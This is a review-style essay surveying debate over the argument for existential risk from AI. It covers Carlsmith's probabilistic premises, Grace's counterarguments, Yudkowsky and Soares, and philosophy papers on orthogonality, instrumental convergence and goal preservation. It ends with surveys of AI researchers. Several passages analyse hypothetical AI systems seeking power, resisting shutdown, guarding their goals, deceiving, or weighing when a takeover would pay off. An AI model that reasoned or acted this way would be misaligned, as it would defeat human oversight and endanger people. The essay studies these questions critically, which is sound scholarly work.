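Because Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities, disagreement matters most over the two premises he put at 40 per cent: that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that people would fail to contain the damage. Someone who is certain of either one, but otherwise agrees with him, gets a total of 12.8 per cent. Someone who puts both at 70 per cent gets about 16 per cent. Certainty that strong incentives will exist raises the total to only 6.4 per cent.

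Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. A person who gives each of six premises 90 per cent ends up at 53 per cent, but would have ended up higher with fewer premises. Carlsmith discussed this problem and added a version with fewer steps as a check. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, such as if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He called his numbers unstable and subjective.

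#### What replaces the maximiser

Carlsmith replaced the maximiser with "agentic planning". A system does this if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It need not have an explicit objective function, maximise expected utility or plan all the time. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in every situation. It can consist of many parts that do not themselves plan, which is his answer to Drexler's argument about services.

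By this definition, MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to choose moves, is a planner, but thermostats and twitching robots are not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner only if it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. MuZero is harmless because its model covers only the game. Carlsmith therefore also required "strategic awareness", meaning that the system can work out what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from switching it off, and uses that knowledge when it plans.

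The old argument depended on the claim that most incomplete objectives lead to extreme means. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems seek power on some of the inputs they meet, which they would do because power helps with many objectives. He distinguished this power-seeking from ordinary accidents. A melted nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable planner with a conflicting objective might.

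He also noted several reasons for doubt, drawing on an unpublished list of Garfinkel's. Many valuable tasks may not need planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and developers may avoid it if it proves dangerous. He still thought planning was useful enough that there would probably be strong incentives to build systems capable of it. He also doubted that an early failure would lead directly to disaster, since people might recall products, pass laws or ban certain systems, as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But these corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if cautious developers fell behind reckless ones.

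Carlsmith's definition of planning remains loose. A system counts as planning if it works in a way that is similar enough to planning to justify the same predictions, but he did not say how similar it must be. He said that confusion about such abstractions was one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. Other people still found his division of the argument into premises useful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his, so that evidence about whether a system can tell if it is in training, for example, bears on one identifiable step. AI researchers also rated a talk he gave on the report.

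### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Katja Grace thought the looseness could hide a gap in the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins with an outline she had assembled from many conversations ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In this outline, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, and their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, so the systems will probably make the future very bad.

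Her main objection was that "goal-directed" may change meaning between the first claim and the second. Companies have good reason to want systems that push towards some outcome in a range of circumstances, which supports the first claim. But the reason for expecting most goals to be deadly is that a utility maximiser has some use for every resource and takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, and a system can push towards an outcome without doing that.

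Grace called systems of this kind pseudo-agents. All real agents are pseudo-agents to some degree, because perfect maximisation takes too much computation, and humans may already be similar enough to maximisers to be alarming. At the other end of the range, furthest from a maximiser, she imagined a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its rules led it to examine its own design.

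Grace also argued that if maximisers with slightly wrong goals do great damage, as the argument assumes, then even their milder failures will annoy the people who use them. Customers should then prefer systems that stop short of maximisation, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She accepted that the systems customers prefer might still be more goal-directed than is good for society, since customers do not bear all the harm.

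A defender can reply that rules are not enough for the hardest tasks. In a forum discussion from the same period, one commenter argued that language models owe their abilities to imitating people, which may make them as good as the best human in every field but not much better. On this view, a system that goes much further must choose actions by their consequences, so the classic arguments apply to it. Another participant answered that a model trained on protein sequences learns to predict proteins without imitating anyone who plans. The example shows that ability can come from sources other than imitating planners, but not that prediction alone could produce, say, a ten-year research programme. Grace's gap is therefore smaller for ambitious projects but remains for most other work.

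#### How wrong a goal can be

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that nobody would want. Grace compared this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but the AI systems of 2022 almost never did. She argued that if a system learned values from data as well as these systems had learned faces, its errors might be small. She made an exception for the deceptive networks described by Hubinger and colleagues, whose real goals could be arbitrarily far from the ones they showed in training.

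Her comparison is strongest for a system that produces typical examples. A maximiser can pick out the rare cases that a model gets wrong, as it would with the predictor that Davis's rule required. The danger of a small error therefore depends on how hard the system searches, and so on how close it is to being a maximiser.

Grace also noted that a person who wants romance could in principle benefit from ruling the universe, but that this would be a ridiculous way to pursue romance. She saw no proof that taking over would be so much easier for AI systems that it became their best move. Some goals are also short-term, and winning a timed chess game does not require decades of gathering resources. She observed that the whole argument could be rewritten about corporations, which are far more capable than any individual and pursue goals that differ from most people's. Yet few people expect corporations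 to end humanity. She expected the reply that corporations consist of humans who restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough, and said the argument should then mention those conditions.

Carlsmith had mentioned one of them in his 2021 report. He wrote that human organisations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a corporation without humans would not be. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on how far AI systems replace the people around them.

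Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion is compatible with both Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent and his later figure of more than 10 per cent.

### Whether the case ever needed a maximiser

The forum discussion about language models had begun with a writer who was confused that people at MIRI still used expected utility maximisers as the standard example of dangerous AI. The writer pointed out that humans, animals and existing AI systems do not seem to have one fixed ranking of all outcomes, and that nobody knew of a training method that selects for one. The writer concluded that arguments from maximisation were "mostly disconnected from reality", but still planned to work on AI safety because systems that pursue goals, seek power or outcompete people looked dangerous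 enough without such a ranking.

The writer was responding to a message about an AI whose sole goal was to fill the universe with granite spheres. Some commenters replied that the message did not depend on the AI having a single goal, since an AI with a thousand equally strange goals would threaten people just as much. The writer accepted that it had been unfair to criticise the message on this point. Another commenter asked for a recent example of anyone relying on expected utility. Others explained that the idea survived because researchers had no good formal theory of weaker kinds of goal pursuit, and because a maximiser is easier to reason about, since it has at least some chance of staying the same when it examines and modifies itself.

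Garfinkel and Ngo suggested in 2019 that the arguments for AI risk had drifted. Carlsmith saw some drift but thought the basic idea had stayed much the same, that advanced agents would be powerful and might have reason to disempower people if their objectives were bad. Both views are partly right. A defender who stops assuming a utility maximiser can keep Bostrom's account of instrumental goals, which applies to any capable planner with long-term aims, but needs another argument for Omohundro's conclusion that an advanced system would turn itself into a maximiser.

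In another discussion, a commenter tried to defend that conclusion by narrowing the argument's scope. The commenter said the argument had always been about artificial systems that can reshape the world as humans do, only better, rather than about AI systems in general. On this view, any such system would behave approximately like the agents of game theory, and current models were harmless because they were not yet such systems. But if every harmless system is classed as not yet the right kind, no observation of current models can count against the claim. Danaher had found the same difficulty in the treacherous turn.

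Someone else in that discussion offered a better test, which is whether people and organisations that achieve a great deal behave this way. Many people refuse to lie even when they are sure they would get away with it. A rule against murder hardly hinders someone who wants to become rich, and working out the exact sum for which they would break it would not make them much richer. If this is right, a system could be very effective and still keep firm rules about its own actions.

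### Alien drives and safe behaviour

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the pessimistic case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training leaves a machine with many strange drives that happened to earn high scores, rather than one tidy goal, just as evolution left people with tastes that have little to do with passing on genes. At least one of these drives is likely to be open-ended, so the machine can always satisfy it slightly more by using more matter and energy. A superintelligence would be able to take over the world to satisfy that drive, and the world it then made would be worthless to humans.

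Carlsmith (2025) criticised this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He allowed that trained systems might have strange drives, but noted that they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so have concepts such as honesty early on. Evolution could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness in the same way, because early humans had no concept of it. His main objection was that a strange drive, even an open-ended one, is not enough to make a system attempt a takeover.

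He thought the choice depends on how satisfied the system is with its best permitted option, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes failure, and how much it dislikes the means of gaining power. Suppose it values its best permitted option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it also dislikes deceiving people enough to subtract 20 from the value of any plan that requires it, a takeover that requires deception is worth at most 80, less than the permitted option.

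Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume that the machine is certain to succeed and has so many routes to success that its scruples can't rule out all of them. It would then choose an option it values at 100 over one it values at 90, or even 99.9. Carlsmith accepted that this might be true of an overwhelmingly powerful machine, but he did not think it had to be true of the less powerful systems that could help researchers make later ones safe.

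#### Rules about actions

Carlsmith put much of his hope in motives that apply to actions, such as a person's refusal to lie. A person with this motive will not lie now even to prevent five of their own lies later. Likewise, a system that follows instructions in this way checks whether its next action is permitted. It will let people switch it off, even though that will stop it from following any later instructions.

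An outcome-based utility function fits such a system badly, because the system is not trying to minimise the total number of lies or disobedient acts. Carlsmith suggested that a function that changes from moment to moment could describe it, and he saw nothing in the coherence theorems to rule that out. Like Grace, he thought the losses from incoherence might be too small to matter, since a person who wants to succeed usually gains more from exercise or a public speaking class than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

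Carlsmith thought these motives could tolerate more error than long-term goals. Take an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference does not matter if those cases never arise in the AI's work, or if it behaves harmlessly when they do. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, but people can still rely on them to recognise most cats. Searching for the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like tests its concept of a cat much more harshly than having it sort photographs. He thought that refusing forbidden actions is more like sorting than like such a search.

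In the takeover example, this can fail if the system's scruple covers only deception and it finds a route to power that is certain to work without any. The takeover is then worth 100 again. Carlsmith called this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and LeCun's penalty for pressing the button had the same flaw. If success were worth 10,000, a scruple that subtracts 20 would hardly matter. An absolute prohibition would avoid that, but a system that may never take even a tiny risk of breaking a rule might be useless. People also can't simply avoid giving systems long-term aims, because they will want some systems to work towards results over years. But Carlsmith pointed out that a ten-year business plan gives a system no commercial reason to care about the distant future of the galaxy.

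He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had shown that strange motives would produce strange behaviour on some inputs, but not that this behaviour would be catastrophic on the inputs that matter. He still considered it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power.

### Amodei's charge of vagueness

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote that people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thought people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*,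 recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

He objected most to the hidden assumption that an AI model must single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found its models to be psychologically much more complicated than that. He still considered a more moderate version of the pessimistic position plausible, and his essay included unpredictable or misaligned goals in advanced systems among the main risks.

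The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and consistent with what Amodei had said before. A critic on LessWrong was harsher, arguing that the pull towards power is a well-established feature of markets, games, biology and war, and that the good behaviour of current models shows only that they are still weak. According to this critic, a system without that pull would not be powerful enough for what people want from it. The critic added that even if one developer built a powerful system without it, somebody else could build a stronger one with it, and with less effort.

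Another commenter defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might recognise that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing its software. If training had shaped it to write code, and not to maximise the probability that the code gets written, it could understand this argument and go on writing code. The commenter noted that people work in both ways. Reaching the Moon requires reasoning about consequences, but experts in an established field often see the right move without calculating. The commenter considered it an open question how far developers can choose between the two for very capable systems.

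The critic's remark about a stronger rival does not answer this defence, because it concerns reckless developers and not what a carefully trained system would do. Carlsmith's premises separate the two issues. Competition between developers bears on incentives and on people's ability to correct failures, while the programming agent bears on whether safe systems are much harder to build. Older versions of the argument would have included both issues in the assumption that the machine maximises something.

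Amodei's criticism is fair when someone presents the restated argument as proof, but Carlsmith never did. His version has a more precise structure than the utility-maximiser argument, because a critic can reject one step and calculate how the overall probability changes. However, it is less precise about the kind of machine involved. Dangerous behaviour follows from the exact definition of a utility maximiser under stated conditions, though perhaps no real system meets that definition. Many real systems may meet Carlsmith's definition of a planner, including a programming agent that plans its work, but the definition does not determine which of them would seek power. To find out, researchers have to measure how far ahead a system plans, which methods it refuses to use, and whether it still refuses them when the stakes are high.

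## Philosophy journals test the premises, from 2021

While Carlsmith and Grace were restating the whole case for AI risk, philosophers began examining its premises in journals, usually one at a time. They asked whether an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, whether most goals would give it reason to seek power, and whether it would protect its goals.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In that case nobody can combine them to reach the conclusion. Their argument runs like this:

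1. People who predict a loss of control have general intelligence in mind, meaning human abilities in nearly every field, only greater.
2. People who defend the orthogonality thesis have instrumental intelligence in mind, meaning skill at finding the means to a given goal.
3. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. A general superintelligence could presumably do the same, so the orthogonality thesis is doubtful for general intelligence.
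4. A system with only instrumental intelligence stays within the problem that people set it. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody.
5. If the system can step outside its problem and think about its electricity supply, there is no clear reason why it could not also think about whether its goal is worth having.

Müller and Cannon illustrated the last step with a greatly improved Go program. Believers in the argument expect the program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they do not expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon thought this distinction was arbitrary.

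The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had commented on a draft, replied about two months after the paper came out. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argued that the program can have all of these thoughts. It can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it may conclude that it does not. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games, then killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero. If it means a loss of happiness, the program can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and do it anyway, because only wins affect its choices.

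So the same sense of "intelligence" can work in both premises. Skill at prediction and planning in every field, including predicting what people will call wrong, could be enough to defeat human opposition, and it could serve any goal. Müller and Cannon's examples fit this reading. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may give up a battle to win the war, but the general is still choosing means to victory. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but the adult presumably cared about the child before the game began.

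Their objection would succeed if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubted that all three were true, but he admitted that part of his own reasoning assumed at least one was false. Even if they are all true, people may not be safe. Bostrom had considered the possibility that morality requires turning nearly all matter into whatever form feels the most pleasure, and human brains are far from the best form for that.

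Müller and Cannon have a better case against the assumption that a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's would have one fixed goal. Humans are the only known example of such broad intelligence, and they change their goals. Häggström suggested that people do this because they are confused about what they want, but he offered little evidence. However, Müller and Cannon accepted that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so their argument leaves much of the original worry unanswered.

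### What is useful and what an agent will pursue

In "Will AI avoid exploitation?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), Adam Bales questioned a different premise, that optimisation will turn advanced systems into expected utility maximisers because any other agent is open to sure losses. Tarsney is also sceptical of this premise in "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025), and cites Bales alongside Thornley's work on coherence. But several philosophers, including Tarsney, have assumed a maximiser for the sake of argument and asked whether it would seek power.

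In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejected this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He wrote that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he does not try to become one because he would probably fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argued that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

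Thorstad also noted that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thought most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

### Gallow's random desires

A defender can answer that these examples rely on human desires, and that a machine's desires might be nothing like ours. Gallow therefore imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. His model gives every complete way that things could turn out, which he calls a world, a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. She then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The draw meets three conditions:

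- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
- The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Gallow also lets the description of a world include what Sia did to bring it about. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi, for example, and prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the Earth.

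He proved that in any one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, even if A is seizing power and B is gardening. With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, but the probability of choosing each is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of acts. With four acts, that minimum is 12.5 per cent.

Gallow did find some biases, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the numbers all come from the same bell curve. Act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of two worlds with equal probability. Averaging two random numbers tends to cancel out extremes, so B and C are less likely than A to score very high. A is Sia's best choice about 37 per cent of the time, and B and C about 32 per cent each.

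Sia also has a bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. In two of the three possible worlds, she keeps her desires. If the values she assigns to these worlds come from the same bell curve, each world is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

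For a similar reason, Sia tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one, the first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

Gallow thought these biases gave at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. The bias towards certainty could count against Sia improving her own mind, because doing so may make her future less predictable. The bias towards more choices doesn't always favour survival either. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices than the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to start by playing.

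He added that a bias can make an act more likely than the alternatives without making it likely. In the example with three acts, A is the most likely act, but Sia still does something else 63 per cent of the time.

Gallow had posted a draft on LessWrong, where one reader objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, and nine of them begin with improving technology. Even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, there is a 90% chance that her favourite begins with improving technology. The reader said that this is what people mean by instrumental convergence. Asked about plans of this kind, Gallow replied that Sia is biased towards an early act that features in many plans, but also against it if those plans leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in that case.

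Another reader raised a serious objection to the independence condition, which is that similar worlds usually appeal to the same agent. Someone who likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably also like one with a thousand and one, but in Gallow's model, how much an agent values one world is unrelated to how much it values the other. Gallow replied, fairly, that anyone who rejects his way of drawing desires at random should say which probabilities they have in mind when they claim that most desires lead to power-seeking.

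### Tarsney on power

Tarsney tried to defend what is right in the claim. He defined an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. He then assigned the agent a utility function at random, under weaker conditions than Gallow's. The random draw must not favour any outcome, rule out any utility function, or produce an agent that is indifferent to everything, but the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

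Under these conditions, if one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thought that money, energy or computing power might extend the range in this way. Survival usually does too, because a surviving agent could get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, while a destroyed agent can no longer influence anything.

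This conflicts with Gallow less than it seems to, because in both models agents are more likely to take the position with more options. Suppose one position gives the agent prize a, and another lets it choose between a and b. In Tarsney's model, half of random agents prefer b and take the position with the choice. The other half prefer a, which they can get from either position, so they pick one at random. In total, three-quarters of agents take the position with the choice. In Gallow's model, getting a from one position is a different world from getting a from the other. That makes three worlds, two of which involve the choice, so two-thirds of agents take that position.

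Gallow had warned that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends without incurring costs, power is useful by definition, but so is being able to dance the Macarena without incurring costs. Tarsney admitted that his simplest results were elementary, but thought they still had implications for behaviour. An agent that would gain in every direction will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to secure those gains.

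The larger difficulty is that one real position rarely includes all the options of another, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all positions by power can correctly predict, for every pair, which position a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example that can be shown with ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine keep a probability of 1/12 each. The table shows the best expected utility available to two kinds of agent.

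| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We cannot predict which position a random agent will choose unless we know which kind is more common.

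But both would get a utility of 1 if they could bring about any outcome they liked with certainty. Tarsney therefore thought that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Even they might not seek it if they would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt or could already expect to do very well without it. In a world of many powerful agents who limit each other, we may learn little about what any of them will do from the fact that power is useful. Bostrom had made a similar qualification about resources in 2012.

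Tarsney also pointed out that one agent can have power, in his sense, without reducing anyone else's. If each friend in a group ordering a pizza would go along with anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents who want different things and refuse to compromise would have to compete for power. Tarsney did not claim that developers will produce AI systems with anything like random goals, and Thorstad's objection that Turner's theorems show little about the values agents are likely to have applies here too.

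### When an agent drops its goal

Gallow considered desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not belong there. They distinguished means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, having good reasons for your ends. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and they argued that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to any goal it has.

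Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips and makes 100 a day. On Monday night it can erase this goal, in which case it will make no more clips instead of another 400 by the end of Friday. Suppose it does. It made clips on Monday, when it wanted them, and stopped on Tuesday, when it no longer did. There is no day when it wants clips but doesn't make them, so it is hard to say when it was irrational.

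A defender can reply that on Monday night the machine still has its goal and can predict what erasing it would do. Suppose the machine could instead keep the goal but smash its clip-making equipment. It would lose the same 400 clips, and it would clearly be failing to take the means to its goal. An expected utility maximiser that values only clips scores both acts at 0 and carrying on at 400, so it carries on.

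Bostrom had reasoned in the same way in 2003. Häggström accepted this reasoning in his reply to Müller and Cannon, but gave an exception. In his example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

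The timing argument therefore does little to show that a machine is safe if it uses its current utility function to score every plan, including plans to change that function. Such a machine will guard its goal whether or not rationality requires it to. The argument is more useful against the broader claim that any sufficiently rational agent will guard its goals, whatever its design. A system whose goals drift as it learns, without it ever choosing to change them, may never fail to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

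### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were more sympathetic to the case for AI risk. They organised it around an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to control their own future, at any time in the next few thousand years. They then asked how one of the premises might turn out false, and found four main "survival stories":

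- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. At 30 per cent each, the risk is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Adding a premise to Carlsmith's method tends to lower its risk estimate, whereas leaving a way to survive out of this one raises the estimate.

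The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this problem in a commentary, so he treated the result as an upper bound on the risk. He suggested that humanity might also survive because well-behaved AI systems restrain dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story but doubted that they had missed much else. They compared their method to listing the reasons why a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison favours their method, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI.

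In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Svarc defended the third survival story. Nation states have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc argued that the pessimists need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the system's best option overall, even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc also found the evidence for badly learned goals unimpressive. In one example, a model that had learned to work out the value of expressions asked the user an unnecessary question before answering.

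Thorstad also argued that the degree of misalignment matters. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but endangers no one. The argument for AI risk requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that wants something else so much that this desire outweighs everything people would lose.

Cappelen and colleagues answered that they were giving reasons to assign successful alignment a lower probability, not trying to prove that it would fail. They also thought the comparison with states was too reassuring. States deter each other because they can do each other comparable damage, but people may have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. Citing Gallow and Tarsney, they agreed that the exact force of instrumental convergence was still under investigation. They suggested that it would be stronger for systems that people constantly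 replace and whose goals they frustrate.

Cappelen and colleagues wrote that it was enough for their purposes if reasoning from the usefulness of power took "a few percentage points off the probability of alignment". The original argument relied almost entirely on the usefulness of power to get from a wrong objective to disaster. Cappelen and colleagues rely on it much less, so Gallow's and Svarc's objections weaken their case less.

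### How the philosophical reception changed

The philosophers who discussed *Superintelligence* between 2014 and 2016 often rejected its starting point. Searle denied that computers have desires, and Floridi thought true AI utterly implausible. Gallow also wondered why an intelligent system must have desires, but he put that question aside and asked what would follow if it did. This made it much easier for readers to see exactly where they disagree, because they can reject his independence condition and calculate how the result changes. Searle's review contains no assumption that they could vary in this way. Danaher's paper on the treacherous turn was closer to the later work, because he examined whether one inference was sound.

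The move to philosophy journals was only partial. Searle wrote for the *New York Review of Books* and Floridi partly for a general audience, while most of the later papers appeared in philosophy journals such as *Ratio* and *Philosophical Studies*. But Chalmers had already published in a journal in 2010, and Davis in 2015. Philosophers also kept using the forums. Cannon presented the *Ratio* paper on LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would find mistakes in it, and Gallow posted his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, to get feedback.

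Many of the early critics were prominent outsiders, such as Brooks, Ng and Searle, who commented briefly. The later critics had closer ties to the people they criticised. Müller had edited the journal issue in which Bostrom published "The Superintelligent Will". Gallow wrote his draft on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk from AI. Southan, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Rhyss, reported that the paper on timing came out of a project whose members belonged to a reading group led by Bales. Tarsney thanked Bales, Sharadin, Thornley and Thorstad for comments on his paper.

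These ties probably improved the papers, since critics and defenders could correct each other before publication. But few of the participants trained AI systems, and they could not work out from their theorems which goals training produces. Gallow concluded that somebody would have to study what desires future AI systems are likely to have, or whether they will have any.

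## What AI researchers said when surveyed and interviewed, 2016–2026

AI researchers have answered questions about the argument since 2016, when Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts and three colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 responses. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times, and other researchers have held long interviews or tested which explanations of AI risk their colleagues find convincing.

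### Russell's argument as a survey question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the survey question about the argument. The question quotes Russell's 2014 comment, including its sentence about an objective that depends on only k of n variables and its comparison to a genie who grants exactly what you ask for. Respondents then said whether this argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is.

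About two thirds of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but only about a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Roughly a third or more must therefore have thought it important but less valuable to work on than other problems. These two views are consistent, and close to the position of Andrew Ng, who saw no useful work to do yet.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked a larger group the same question, drawing respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 41 per cent called the problem "very important" and another 13 per cent called it "among the most important problems in the field". A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on.

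In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it crazy that so few people had chosen the top category. A reader replied that a problem's importance depends on having a reasonable way to attack it, not on how much is at stake. This would explain why researchers call the problem hard and important but prefer to work on something else, though that is a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons.

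The question also combines several claims, since Russell's passage covers an objective that fails to match human values, a system that protects itself and gathers resources, and variables pushed to extremes. Someone who worries that a hospital's software will maximise the wrong number could call the problem very important without believing that any AI system will resist being switched off.

The 2023 survey also asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But "take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. This is a fairly sceptical answer, because a single power-seeking system would be enough to make the statement true.

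In 2023, about 55 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2016, 74 people described the misunderstandings they thought most important. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI will control us or come into conflict with us, and five mentioned the idea that AI will go outside its programming.

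### From 2016 to the fourth survey

Researchers became much more supportive of safety research in general. In 2016, 47 per cent wanted it to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found 68 per cent, and AI Impacts found 70 per cent in 2023. The surveys defined safety research differently, so the exact rise is uncertain, but most of it seems to have come before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

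Estimates of the chance of disaster changed less over the same years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the main paper on the first survey, reports that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median from a survey six years after the first. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023.

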